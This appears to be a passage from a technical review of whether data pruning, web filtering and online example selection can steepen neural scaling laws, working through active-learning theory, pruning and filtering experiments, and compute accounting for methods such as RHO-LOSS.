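*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) describes this difference with a quantity called the star number. This is the size of the largest set of examples that some classifier labels in such a way that flipping any one label, and keeping the rest, gives the labels of a rival classifier. The star number is 2 for cutoffs and infinite for intervals. With accurate labels, the number of labels needed grows as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite but, in the worst case, as 1/ε if it is infinite.

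The star number is also infinite for flat boundaries in two or more dimensions, such as the perceptron's. The exponential savings for perceptrons therefore depend on how the inputs are distributed, and would disappear for the least favourable distribution. Hanneke notes that theorists have proved such savings for nearly uniform inputs, which resemble those Sorscher and colleagues assumed.

The predictions also depend on whether the learner may invent examples. In a method called query by committee, the learner designs inputs on which the predictions of several candidate students differ as much as possible, and a perceptron's error then falls exponentially. *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning* (Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2019) points out that designing inputs is often impossible in practice. For example, not every list of numbers describes a real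 molecule. The paper calculates the best result that any method could get by choosing from a fixed pool. Nearly all subsets of a given size are about as informative as a random one, and the much better ones are exponentially rare, but practical algorithms came close to finding the best. Even the best subset cannot give the learner more information than the labels of the whole pool would. Unless the selection uses prior knowledge of the answer, the error can therefore fall no faster than N divided by the size of the pool.

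### Noisy labels

The exponential results above assume that labels are always right. If even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, let ε be the error beyond that classifier's. Hanneke and Yang give bounds for several kinds of noise. The table shows how many labels another halving of ε takes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Labels | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, cutoff on a line | 2 times as many | 1 more label |
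| Few examples are close to a coin toss | 2.8 times as many | 2 times as many |
| The best classifier is wrong on a fixed share of examples | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |

In the last row, choosing examples changes only the coefficient. If the best classifier is wrong on a share ν of examples, a learner that chooses well needs roughly 1/ν times fewer labels, or 10 times fewer when ν is 10 percent. These worst-case bounds assume only a limit on how often the best classifier is wrong, not on where its mistakes occur.

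The middle row requires a stronger assumption, that the share of examples whose label probabilities are within γ of 1/2 is proportional to γ. Choosing examples then raises the exponent from 2/3 to 1, so the benefit can exceed a constant factor even when labels are noisy.

If each label has at most a 30 percent chance of being wrong, a learner that chooses its examples still needs exponentially fewer labels than random sampling on easy problems like the cutoff. It can ask about several neighbouring examples and take the majority answer, which requires roughly 6 times as many labels as the noise-free case. Examples whose labels are almost pure chance are the main obstacle, because the learner can request many labels for them and learn little. Text has many places where several next words are about equally likely, so the noise-free results are a poor guide to language models.

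### An ideal selector for rare items

The perceptron learns one rule, so a single label can rule out many wrong answers. Hutter's learner memorises separate items, and learning one doesn't help with another. Hutter did not study selection, but the model's formula can be used to calculate how much an ideal selector could save.

Suppose the selector shows the learner each item once, starting with the most common. No selector can do better, because a learner that has seen n examples knows at most n items, and these are the n most common. Its error is the combined frequency of all the other items. With frequencies of about s·i^-(1+s), which add up to 1, this is

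error ≈ n^-s

Under uniform sampling, Hutter's more exact formula gives an error of about c·D^-(s/(1+s)), where c is 1.177 for s = 0.1 and 0.886 for s = 1. Setting the two errors equal and solving for D gives

D ≈ c^((1+s)/s)·n^(1+s)

which is about 6.0·n^1.1 for s = 0.1 and 0.785·n² for s = 1. The table also includes s = 0.4, the value that would give Chinchilla's original data exponent.

| Tail index s | Chosen examples | Error | Uniform examples for the same error |
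|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 thousand | 50% | 12 thousand |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 25% | 24 million |
| 0.4 | 1 thousand | 6.3% | 27 thousand |
| 0.4 | 1 million | 0.4% | 430 million |
| 1 | 1 thousand | 0.1% | 785 thousand |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.0001% | 785 billion |

The ideal selector therefore reaches the exponent s, the highest that changing the sampling can achieve with heavy-tailed data. *Effective Frontiers* suggests pruning as one way to get closer to it. With the ideal selector, halving the error at s = 1 takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many, but at s = 0.1 it still takes about a thousand times as many.

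The calculation assumes that showing each item once is enough, but needing several showings would change only the coefficients. If Liu and Gore are right that the details of the data don't affect the exponent, even an ideal selector would not make a real network's curve steeper.

### Counting the raw pool

Finding the examples is the ideal selector's biggest unstated burden. The item of rank n appears about once in n^(1+s)/s random draws. At s = 0.1, the selector has to search through roughly 40 million draws to find the millionth item, while uniform training needs only 24 million to reach the same error. Training on all 40 million would give an error of 24 percent, slightly better than the 25 percent of the ideal selector's student, because the pool also contains some rarer items.

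Let r be the cost of scoring an example, as a fraction of the cost of training on it. For a model of fixed size, the total cost in units of one training example is

n + r·n^(1+s)/s

The first term is the training and the second is the scoring. Since n^(1+s) grows faster than n, scoring eventually dominates, however cheap it is. From then on, the cost is proportional to n^(1+s), and an error of n^-s is therefore proportional to

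cost^-(s/(1+s))

This is the exponent of uniform sampling again. Selection has raised the exponent for training examples but not for total compute.

A more practical selector shows how large the remaining saving is. It scores each random draw and passes on every item that the learner has not yet seen, without waiting for the most common ones. After D draws, its student has seen exactly the same items as a student trained on everything, so the two have the same error. The chance that the next draw is new equals the current error. Adding up these chances over all draws gives the number of examples kept, which is about (1 + s)·D·error. Uniform training costs D and selective training costs r·D plus the kept examples, so the compute multiplier is

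1/(r + (1 + s)·error)

As the error approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1/r. For a transformer, making a prediction takes about a third of the compute of a full training step, so r is 1/3 if the scorer is as large as the learner. It is about 1/300 if the scorer has a hundredth of the parameters. For s = 0.1 the results are:

| Examples drawn | Error | Share kept | Compute multiplier, r = 1/3 | Compute multiplier, r = 1/300 |
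|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34% | 37% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 18% | 20% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 trillion | 9.5% | 10.5% | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 3 | 300 |

With the small scorer, the multiplier keeps rising over any realistic range and would still be only about 84 after 10^24 draws. An experiment that found the multiplier growing from 2.7 to 9.2 would correctly report a steeper curve over the range it tested. The multiplier approaches its constant limit sooner when scoring takes more compute or the tail is thinner. At s = 1 and r = 1/3, it is within 1 percent of that limit when the error is 0.1 percent.

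This table favours selection because it assumes that the scorer always detects a new item. The measured compute for scoring varies widely between methods, and a scorer that uses little compute also makes mistakes. The perceptron gives much the same result as Hutter's model. Its pool has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so if every example needs a score, the exponential saving in training reduces total compute by at most a constant factor of about 1/r.

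*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) proves that a much smaller set of weighted examples can replace a large dataset with almost no change in the predictions. Its simulations compressed D examples to about 16·√D. If the loss falls as D^-a on the full dataset, the exponent doubles to 2a when the loss is measured against the size of the compressed set. An exponent of 0.285 would become 0.57, and halving the excess loss would take 3.4 times as many examples instead of 11.4. In theory, even stronger compression turns the power law into a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law. But compression requires having the full dataset first, so at the square-root rate, going from a million compressed examples to two million would still require four times as much original data.

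### Avoiding the cost of scoring

The argument that the old exponent returns assumes that every draw is scored again for every training run. Scores can instead be reused, as in the "foundation datasets" that Sorscher and colleagues propose, which are pruned once and then used to train many models. If M models share the scores, each model's share of the scoring compute is 1/M, and the highest possible multiplier rises from 1/r to M/r. With ten models and a scorer as large as the learner, that is 30 instead of 3. This limit is still a constant unless the number of models grows with the pool.

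Reusing a fixed set of scores also means keeping their errors. In the perceptron theory, a probe that is 10 degrees off limits the lasting saving to about a factor of four, however many students share its scores. Updating the scores as the learner improves would remove that limit, but each update would take more compute.

Outside knowledge can remove the need to search. A dictionary's compilers have already found the words, including very rare ones, and listed each once. Training a model on its entries would come close to the ideal selector's result without scoring millions of pages. Knowledge about the answer can also help. Exponential savings are generally impossible with the less favourable kinds of noise in Hanneke and Yang's analysis. But Zhang, Mahdavi and Jin (2013), in *Beating the Minimax Rate of Active Learning with Prior Knowledge*, proved that a learner can recover them for some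 distributions if it knows the length of the best classifier's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). That knowledge might come from a related task that someone has already solved. The proof also needs fairly strong assumptions, including that the best classifier is linear.

The third way is to generate examples as needed, as query by committee does for the perceptron. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) compared a fixed process for generating synthetic images with one designed to produce images that are informative for the classifier. The second process reached the same accuracy with 7.5 times fewer images on a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. On the version with 1,000 categories, it performed better with 20 times fewer images. These figures don't include the compute needed to generate the images. The paper's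 theory also predicts that concentrating too narrowly on hard examples makes the classifier worse.

How much generating examples can help depends on what the model needs to learn. A program can write any number of new arithmetic problems, each as hard as the model needs, without searching for them. But a rare fact about the world has to come from an existing source, and if the generator learned it from a uniformly sampled corpus, its developers have already spent compute searching for it.

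## Experiments that select the training set in advance

Experiments on real networks partly support the theory that well-chosen examples can beat a power law, but the best evidence comes from small image collections. On ImageNet, pruning reduces the number of images needed by only about a fifth. Filtering raw web data saves more, but its advantage shrinks as the training budget grows, because a strict filter leaves too little data for a long training run.

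### Pruning labelled images

Sorscher and colleagues tested their perceptron predictions on convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They scored every image for difficulty, kept the hardest ones and trained a new network on those. They repeated this, varying the number of images they started with and the fraction they kept.

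The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments used a score called EL2N, which is the average distance between an image's correct label and the predictions of about ten briefly trained networks. The ImageNet experiments used a memorization score, which is the increase in a network's chance of classifying an image correctly when that image is in its training set. A high memorization score means the network cannot learn to classify the image from the rest of the collection.

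The networks behaved much as the theory predicted. Keeping the hardest images helped when the raw pool was large and hurt when it was small. Keeping a fixed share of each pool gave the same exponent as random selection. When Sorscher and colleagues kept smaller shares of larger pools, the lowest error for each number of kept images fell faster than a power law.

As in the theory, that faster decline does not count the work of labelling and scoring an ever larger raw pool. It also depends on a good score. On SVHN, the error could not fall below a power law when the scoring network had trained for only 4 passes over the data, but this limit was absent after 40 passes.

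ImageNet was much harder to prune. Sorscher and colleagues compared eight published scores, and most of them did poorly. Even with the best score, they could drop only about 20 percent of the images without raising the error. Training on the remaining 80 percent for the same number of passes gives a compute multiplier of 1.25, not counting the compute used for scoring. Using 1.25 times the data would lower the error by only about 7 percent, at the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures, which may explain why so little was left to prune.

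With every score Sorscher and colleagues used, pruning also made the categories more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy. Ranking all images together removes the most from categories with many easy images. They therefore partly rebalanced the categories in all their ImageNet experiments.

Selecting images reduced the amount of data needed by more when a network had already been trained on other images. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well on CIFAR-10 when fine-tuned on a selected 10 percent of the training images as when fine-tuned on all of them. This reduction applies only to the fine-tuning data, and the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

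### A score that needs no labels

The memorization score takes a great deal of compute, and like the other published scores it needs a label for every image. Sorscher and colleagues developed a cheaper one that needs no labels:

1. A network trained without labels turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
2. A standard clustering method, k-means, groups the lists and finds the centre of each group.
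3. The score is the distance from an image to its nearest centre, measured by the angle between the two lists.

The method discards images near a centre first, because they are typical and often nearly interchangeable, and keeps the unusual images far from every centre. Making the number of groups ten times larger or smaller than ImageNet's 1,000 categories hardly affected the results.

This score matched memorization until only 70 to 80 percent of the images remained, so it reduces the resources needed for pruning without making pruning much more effective. It is less certain to work on raw web data, because an unusual picture there may be junk, while in a curated collection it is probably a rare but valid example. Instead of keeping unusual images, web filters often discard whatever looks least like good data.

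### When pruning does worse than random choice

In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue that score-based pruning cannot deliver the exponential gains because it fails when only a small share of the data remains. They tested three scores on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The first measures how much an example would change the network, the second how uncertain the network is about the example, and the third how much an image must be altered before the network classifies it differently. All three generally did worse than random selection when they kept less than about 30 percent of the images, although the third nearly matched random selection in some tests.

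Selecting examples by a score changes the distribution of the training data. Suppose 95 percent of the examples in some region are labelled "yes" and 5 percent "no". Selecting the most surprising examples keeps mostly the "no" cases. In a simulation with a million examples, Ayed and Hayou found that keeping the top 20 percent by such a score reversed the usual labels over much of the data. The resulting error did not go away with more data.

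They prove that, for two-way classification in general, pruning by score leaves an error gap when the share of examples kept is below some threshold, however large the raw pool becomes. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough, the score depends on the label, and some inputs can have either label. Random pruning leaves no such gap.

This is consistent with the ImageNet result, which kept 80 percent of the images, and with the perceptron theory, where every input has one correct label and the number of parameters grows with the data. Ayed and Hayou also found that one of the scores beat the power law on an artificial dataset with a linear rule and no noise, but it did poorly on two datasets with more complicated rules when only a small share of the data was kept.

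Their objection applies to the step from mild pruning to continued exponential gains. Those gains require keeping a smaller and smaller share of the data as the pool grows, and ordinary scores do worse than random choice when that share is small. Inaccurate scores may be part of the problem, since Ayed and Hayou computed theirs after 1 or 5 passes over the data, but waiting until 10 passes made little difference. Their image tests did not include the label-free score, and their strongest theorem does not cover it. A weaker theorem does, and it shows that every score of this kind fails on some data.

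Adding random examples can correct the distribution of the selected data. The method chooses 90 percent of the kept examples by score and draws the other 10 percent at random from the rest, weighting the random ones more heavily so that they represent all the examples not chosen by score. When 20 percent of the data is kept, each random example counts 41 times as much as one chosen by score. In the simulation, when a moderate share of the data was kept, this mixture needed a third to a half as much data as random selection to reach the same error. When only 10 percent was kept, random selection was still better. On the image datasets, the best mixtures beat random selection, but not always significantly.

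### From raw web pages to a training corpus

Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and remove most of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto measured how much text is kept by the filters of DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways to select text from the same raw pool (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, in the last two rows, are well-known filtered corpora.

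| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

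Deduplication removes copies of the same text. Many pages differ only in a date or a menu, so developers look for near-copies as well as exact ones. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with 15 trillion English tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Removing near-copies across all the snapshots left 3.7 trillion, about a quarter. Without this step, a page that appears in many snapshots would come up many times in training, even under uniform sampling.

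To build a learned quality filter, developers start with examples of the kind of text they want, train a small classifier to recognize it, score every page and keep the pages above a threshold. The choice of examples therefore determines what counts as "quality". FineWeb-Edu, for instance, is a corpus selected for educational text. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu and one from DataComp-LM.

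These classifiers are tiny compared with the language model, so the compute used for scoring hardly limits the compute multiplier. The shortage of text that passes the filter is a bigger problem. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, so it would have to go through the filtered corpus more than five times.

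### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with CLIP models in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They started with 128 million image–text pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for data selection. They used a filter like LAION's to keep the best-matched 10 percent or so, about 12.8 million pairs. They then trained on the filtered set and on the full pool for different lengths of time.

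| Examples seen in training | Passes through the filtered set | Passes through the full pool | Better training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 2.5 | 0.25 | Filtered |
| 128 million | 10 | 1 | Filtered, by 7.5 percentage points |
| 450 million | 35 | 3.5 | About equal |
| 640 million | 50 | 5 | Full pool |

The model learns more from a well-matched pair than from other pairs the first time it sees it, but the pair's value falls with repetition. After 450 million examples, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and pairs that matched less well but that it had rarely seen were more useful.

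At 128 million examples, the filtered set was clearly ahead, so its compute multiplier was above 1. Training on the full pool caught up by 450 million examples, about 3.5 times as many. If accuracy from training on the filtered set did not fall in between, the full pool needed at most 3.5 times the compute to match the filtered result at 128 million, so the multiplier at that budget was no higher than 3.5. It was 1 at 450 million and below 1 after that. These multipliers leave out the compute used for scoring.

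The best strictness changed in the same way with T-MARS, a better filter that hides any text in a picture before comparing the picture with its caption. Otherwise, a picture of a slogan can match a caption with the same words even if the picture shows nothing else useful. According to the fitted curves for ImageNet, it was best to keep the top 10 percent of pairs for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent for longer ones.

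Goyal and colleagues describe this with an exponent that shrinks each time the model sees the same data. If a is the exponent on the first pass and τ is the number of repeats after which it halves, then after k repeats it is

a·(1/2)^(k/τ)

The fitted first-pass exponent was 0.18 for the top tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth tenth. After about four passes, training on the top tenth again helped less than training on new pairs from the worse groups.

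The fit cannot establish that better data steepens the curve, although it seems to show this. Goyal and colleagues gave all the groups the same coefficient, so a group whose data was better by a constant factor would also get a larger exponent. Distinguishing the two cases would require letting both the coefficient and the exponent vary between groups.

Their calculation also does not determine how the crossover changes with pool size. CLIP learns by comparing each picture with many captions, so ten times as many pairs give a hundred times as many possible comparisons. A filtered set from a much larger pool might therefore remain useful through more repetitions.

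*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of text to keep increases with scale even when the model sees nothing twice. If every filter multiplied the value of compute by its own constant, the same filter would be best at every budget. The compute multiplier of at least some filters must therefore depend on scale.

### Balancing quality and repetition

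Liu and colleagues tried to predict the best balance for language models without training a model on each possible mixture. They ranked their deduplicated documents by quality and divided them into six groups. Then they trained models of nine sizes, from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on each of three mixtures, for 27 runs.

Their law replaces compute with "information". Each group of data contributes according to its quality and its number of distinct tokens, and each repeat adds less than the one before. In the fit, a token carries about 2.5 times as much information as one in the next group down. A token from the top 5 percent carries about 40 times as much as one from the group between 60 and 80 percent.

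Despite this large difference, the law does not imply that training only on the top group is best. The table gives recommendations based on the law for a model with 7 billion parameters and a source of 500 billion tokens. The top 5 percent of that source is only 25 billion tokens. The numbers of passes are calculated from the recommended shares.

| Training tokens | Share from the top 5% | Passes through the top 5% | Share from the next 15% | Share from the next 20% |
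|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% | 6.6 | 44% | 0.4% |
| 500 billion | 50% | 9.9 | 49% | 0.7% |
| 800 billion | 44% | 14.0 | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 billion | 40% | 15.8 | 39% | 21% |

Larger models should also use more varied text. At 300 billion training tokens, the recommended share for the top group is 76 percent for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 55 percent for one with 7 billion. In the fitted law, a larger model learns more from a document the first time, so repeats help it less.

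Ordinary power laws did not capture this effect. When Liu and colleagues fitted one to the small models, it predicted lower losses than the larger models reached, even though they enlarged the source in step with the training run to keep the number of passes through each group the same. Their own law predicted the losses of new mixtures and larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 percent.

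That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because losses differ little between mixtures. On 25 new mixtures for one model size, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is useful for ranking mixtures but far from exact. Liu and colleagues also required that no group have a larger share than the group above it. In most of the recommended mixtures for the 7-billion-parameter model, the top two shares are almost equal, so without this rule the best mixture might give the top group a smaller share and repeat it less.

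The law gives every mixture the same exponent in information, but filtering can change how fast the loss falls with compute. With a strict filter, the loss starts lower but falls more slowly as compute grows, because each repeat of the data adds less information than the last.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues studied the case where compute is so plentiful that only the data limits performance. They applied the five filters in the table above to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. For each version, they trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss. They measured loss on three curated or synthetic collections, so the test did not favour messy web text.

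The unfiltered text gave the worst results at small compute budgets, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The filtered versions ran out of text, since RefinedWeb's rules left about 87 million tokens of the sample and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure left about 14 million. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions.

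Larger models could learn even from deliberately damaged text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words in new web documents and added these documents to the original sample. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. Enough false statements, however, would teach a model the wrong facts. In a small check on four exam subjects, far more of the matching web documents supported the correct answer than contradicted it.

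Unfiltered text takes much more training to outperform RefinedWeb when the pool is larger. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore required about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both put the crossover near 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training run. The two methods imply very different models, which makes their agreement less reassuring. One fixes the number of tokens per parameter at 600, which at 10^30 operations means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool. The other fixes the number of passes at four, which means about 170 trillion parameters.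 Both extend a trend by a factor of 24,000 in pool size.

Filtering is still worthwhile for a developer with ample text and limited compute. It becomes a poor choice when compute grows faster than the supply of text.

### Does better data change the exponent?

Two recent scaling laws include data quality explicitly. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extend the Chinchilla formula with a quality measure Q, the share of examples left undamaged:

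L = E + A/N^a_N + B/(D^a_D·Q^g)

Here g measures how much the loss rises when the data is damaged. The experiments used one size of language model, trained on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text from C4. Up to half of the documents had half of their tokens replaced with random ones. The experiments also included a translation model trained on sentence pairs, with half of the tokens blanked out in the damaged pairs.

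For language modelling, a_D was about 0.396 and g about 0.401. Subramanyam and colleagues take a value of g below 1 to mean that models tolerate moderate damage well. But converting quality into an equivalent amount of data means dividing g by a_D, which gives D·Q^1.01. Damaging half of the documents therefore does about as much harm as losing half of them, and cleaning them all has a compute multiplier of about 2 for a model of fixed size. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for translation.

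Those multipliers are the same at every scale because the formula assumes a fixed exponent and a fixed floor. In language modelling, the data fits that assumption reasonably well over a 100-fold range of dataset sizes. Subramanyam and colleagues also cite a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues, in which moderate noise shifted the curve without changing its exponent. But random damage is a poor stand-in for the text that real filters remove, much of which is only less relevant or less well written.

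Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, argue that lost information also raises the loss floor. In one test, they added noise to patients' vital signs, from which a model predicted deaths in hospital. By their measure, the noise left 75, 50 or 25 percent of the relevant information. As the noise increased, the fitted floor rose from 2.65 to 3.78 and then 5.14, while the data exponent fell from 0.284 to 0.244 and then 0.193. At those exponents, halving the data term would take 11, 17 and 36 times as much data.

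This looks like direct evidence that better data steepens the curve, but it conflicts with Han and colleagues' own formula, in which any given amount of noise changes only the coefficient and the floor, not the exponent. The formula may be incomplete, or the falling exponents may come from the difficulty of estimating an exponent and a floor together. The experiment also differs from filtering because it made the inputs themselves less informative, so even a perfect model would predict worse. A web filter changes the training data but not the test.

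No experiment described here shows that a real web filter raises the exponent when the accounting includes the compute used for scoring and the raw pool. The clearest changes with scale are in the opposite direction, with strict filters losing their advantage in longer runs. A direct test would need enough filtered text at every scale to avoid training on the same text twice.

### Filters tuned to benchmarks

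The measured benefit of a filter also depends on the test. If developers select training text that resembles a benchmark, scores on that benchmark can rise without a similar improvement elsewhere. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, in which filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark results without lowering the loss on text regarded as high quality, and a 2021 study by Gao, in which aggressive filtering could hurt performance. Gao suspected that the filter's score became a poor guide to quality once it was used as the target.

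The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' estimate that the best text is worth 40 times as much as poorer text. They calculated loss from accuracy on five benchmarks, including school science questions and MMLU's exam questions, and one of their two classifiers came from a corpus of educational text. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect how closely the best text resembles an exam. Matching training data to one test can worsen results on others, as Wang and colleagues found when their CLIP-selected pairs helped on ImageNet but hurt on the tests of cultural diversity.

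## Experiments that select examples during training

A filter applied before training scores each example only once, but a model may learn a lot from an example early in training and nothing from it later. Online selection rescores examples as the model learns. On images, it has greatly reduced the number of training updates, in one case by a factor of 18. It saves less compute than this because it also has to score many examples that it never trains on. In two large tests on language models, scoring often used more compute than it saved.

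### Why high loss is a poor guide

The obvious approach is to train on the examples the model currently gets most wrong. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) does this with selective backpropagation. The network first makes a prediction on each example, which takes about a third of the compute of a full training step. The method then finds the percentile of the example's loss among recent losses and raises it to a fixed power to get the probability of training on that example. With a power of 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81 percent chance of being used, and one at the 10th percentile has a 1 percent chance.

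Skipping easy examples changes the updates surprisingly little. In one network, the 10 percent of examples with the highest loss pushed more than 80 percent of the parameters in the same direction as the full batch did. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, training that skipped easy examples reached a target error up to 3.5 times faster than ordinary training.

Those collections are fairly clean. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that in data from the web, a high loss often means that the label is wrong. A photograph of a coat labelled "dress" keeps a high loss however good the model becomes, so the method keeps choosing it. When they deliberately corrupted some labels, the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the corrupted ones. Unusual pictures may also have a high loss even when their labels are correct,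 but learning them hardly helps if the test contains little that resembles them.

Evans and colleagues found the same weakness on JFT-300M, where about 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Choosing examples with a high loss was only marginally better than uniform sampling, even before counting the compute used to score examples.

### The learnability score

Mindermann and colleagues start from a more precise aim, which is to find the example that would most reduce the loss on a set of held-out data, H. Training on every candidate to find out would take far too much compute, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If T is everything the model has trained on so far, then

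log p(H | T, example) − log p(H | T) = log p(example | T, H) − log p(example | T)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. An example helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data helps to predict the example. The right-hand side is the example's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model that has also learned from H.

That second model would need updating after every step. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a small reference model trained once, on the held-out data alone. The result is the learnability score, and they call the method RHO-LOSS, for "reducible holdout loss". Some invented losses show how it works:

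| Example | Loss, current model | Loss, reference model | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

High-loss selection would choose the wrong label first, while RHO-LOSS chooses the example in the last row.

On Clothing-1M, a collection of a million web photographs with noisy labels, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling and reached a final accuracy 2 percent higher. All the runs used the same reference model, which was only 62 percent accurate and had trained for 37 times fewer steps than the learners.

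Mindermann and colleagues count passes over the data, not compute, because they assume that spare machines do the scoring. Reducing the number of steps is useful because using more machines to train on larger batches brings diminishing returns, whereas any number of machines can score examples in parallel. But scoring still uses compute. If the learner scores ten candidates for each example it trains on, a step takes 1 + 10/3, or about 4.3, times the usual compute. The 18-fold saving in steps on Clothing-1M then becomes a roughly fourfold saving in compute. That is still large, but Clothing-1M is a favourable case because its labels are so noisy.

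### Scoring with small models

RHO-LOSS can use a small reference model, but the learner still has to make a prediction on every candidate. Evans and colleagues remove that cost by adding a small "online" model, which trains alongside the learner and stands in for it in the score. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch uniformly from the data, twice the size of the batch used for training.
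2. Compute each example's loss under the online model and under the reference model, which is the same size and no longer changes.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first to get the learnability score.
4. Sample half of the examples, favouring those with high scores.
5. Update the learner and the online model on that half.

The method saves compute if

u·(3F_L + k·F_S) + 3F_R < 3F_L

F_L is the compute the learner needs for a prediction on one example, and a full update takes about three times that. F_S is the compute for scoring one candidate, k is the number of candidates per training example, and u is the number of updates needed divided by the number needed under uniform sampling. F_R is the compute the reference model needs for one prediction, and the last term on the left accounts for training that model. With two small models of the same size, F_S is 2F_R.

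Evans and colleagues trained a vision transformer called ViT-L, with 304 million parameters, using scorers that take 47 times less compute per prediction. It needed 26 percent fewer updates. Setting F_L to 1 gives F_R = 0.021 and F_S = 0.043, so with u = 0.74 and k = 2 the left side is

0.74 × (3 + 0.085) + 0.064 = 2.35

The right side is 3, so the method saves about 22 percent of the compute. The inequality leaves out the updates to the online model, which reduce the saving to about 20 percent.

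If the learner instead scores the candidates itself, with the same small reference model and the same 26 percent reduction in updates, F_S is 1.021 and the left side rises to 3.80. The method then uses 27 percent more compute than uniform sampling. If the update reused the learner's predictions on the chosen half, the method would still use about 2 percent more.

The best scorer is small but not as small as possible:

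| Scorer's compute, relative to the learner | Fewer updates | Total compute by the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31% | 17% more |
| 1/47 | 26% | 22% less |
| about 1/1,000 | 16% | 16% less |

Small scorers work only with the right score. Another common rule picks examples that are easy for a reference model, which avoids wrong labels but ignores what the learner has already learned. This rule did well when the scorer used a quarter of the learner's compute, but did worse than uniform sampling when the scorer used 1/13 or 1/47 of the learner's compute.

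Selecting examples during training does not save raw data. A run that needs 74 percent as many updates as uniform training, but draws two candidates for each example it trains on, goes through 1.48 times as many examples.

### What the savings amount to

The headline results of Evans and colleagues, up to 51 percent fewer updates and up to 25 percent less compute, come from different runs. The 51 percent reduction came from an image–text learner whose scorers were as large as the learner itself, and that run took 2.6 times the compute of uniform training. With much smaller scorers, the same learner needed 43 percent fewer updates and 26 percent less compute to match uniform training on ImageNet. On two retrieval tests, it needed 20 to 21 percent less compute.

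In these image–text runs, the learner trained on ALIGN, a noisy collection of 1.8 billion pairs, while the reference model had trained on LTIP, a cleaner collection of 312 million. In a comparison with full-size scorers, the LTIP reference cut the updates needed on ImageNet by 48 percent, and a reference trained on ALIGN cut them by 23 percent. About half of the benefit therefore depended on an existing, better dataset that was not used to train the uniform model.

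A smaller test gave much weaker results. The learner was ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, so even the small scorers used about a fourteenth as much compute as it did. The learner needed 18 percent fewer updates, but total compute fell by only 3 percent. If the online model's own updates are counted, as they appear to be in the paper's image–text results, total compute instead rises by 3 to 4 percent. RHO-LOSS with an equally small reference model saved no updates in this test and used 79 percent more compute.

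Training the reference model alongside the learner, instead of beforehand, reportedly saved 2 percent of compute. That figure is hard to reconcile with the setup, which scored ten candidates for each training example and trained the reference model on all ten. At the stated model sizes, training the reference model this way would alone take about as much compute as training the learner.

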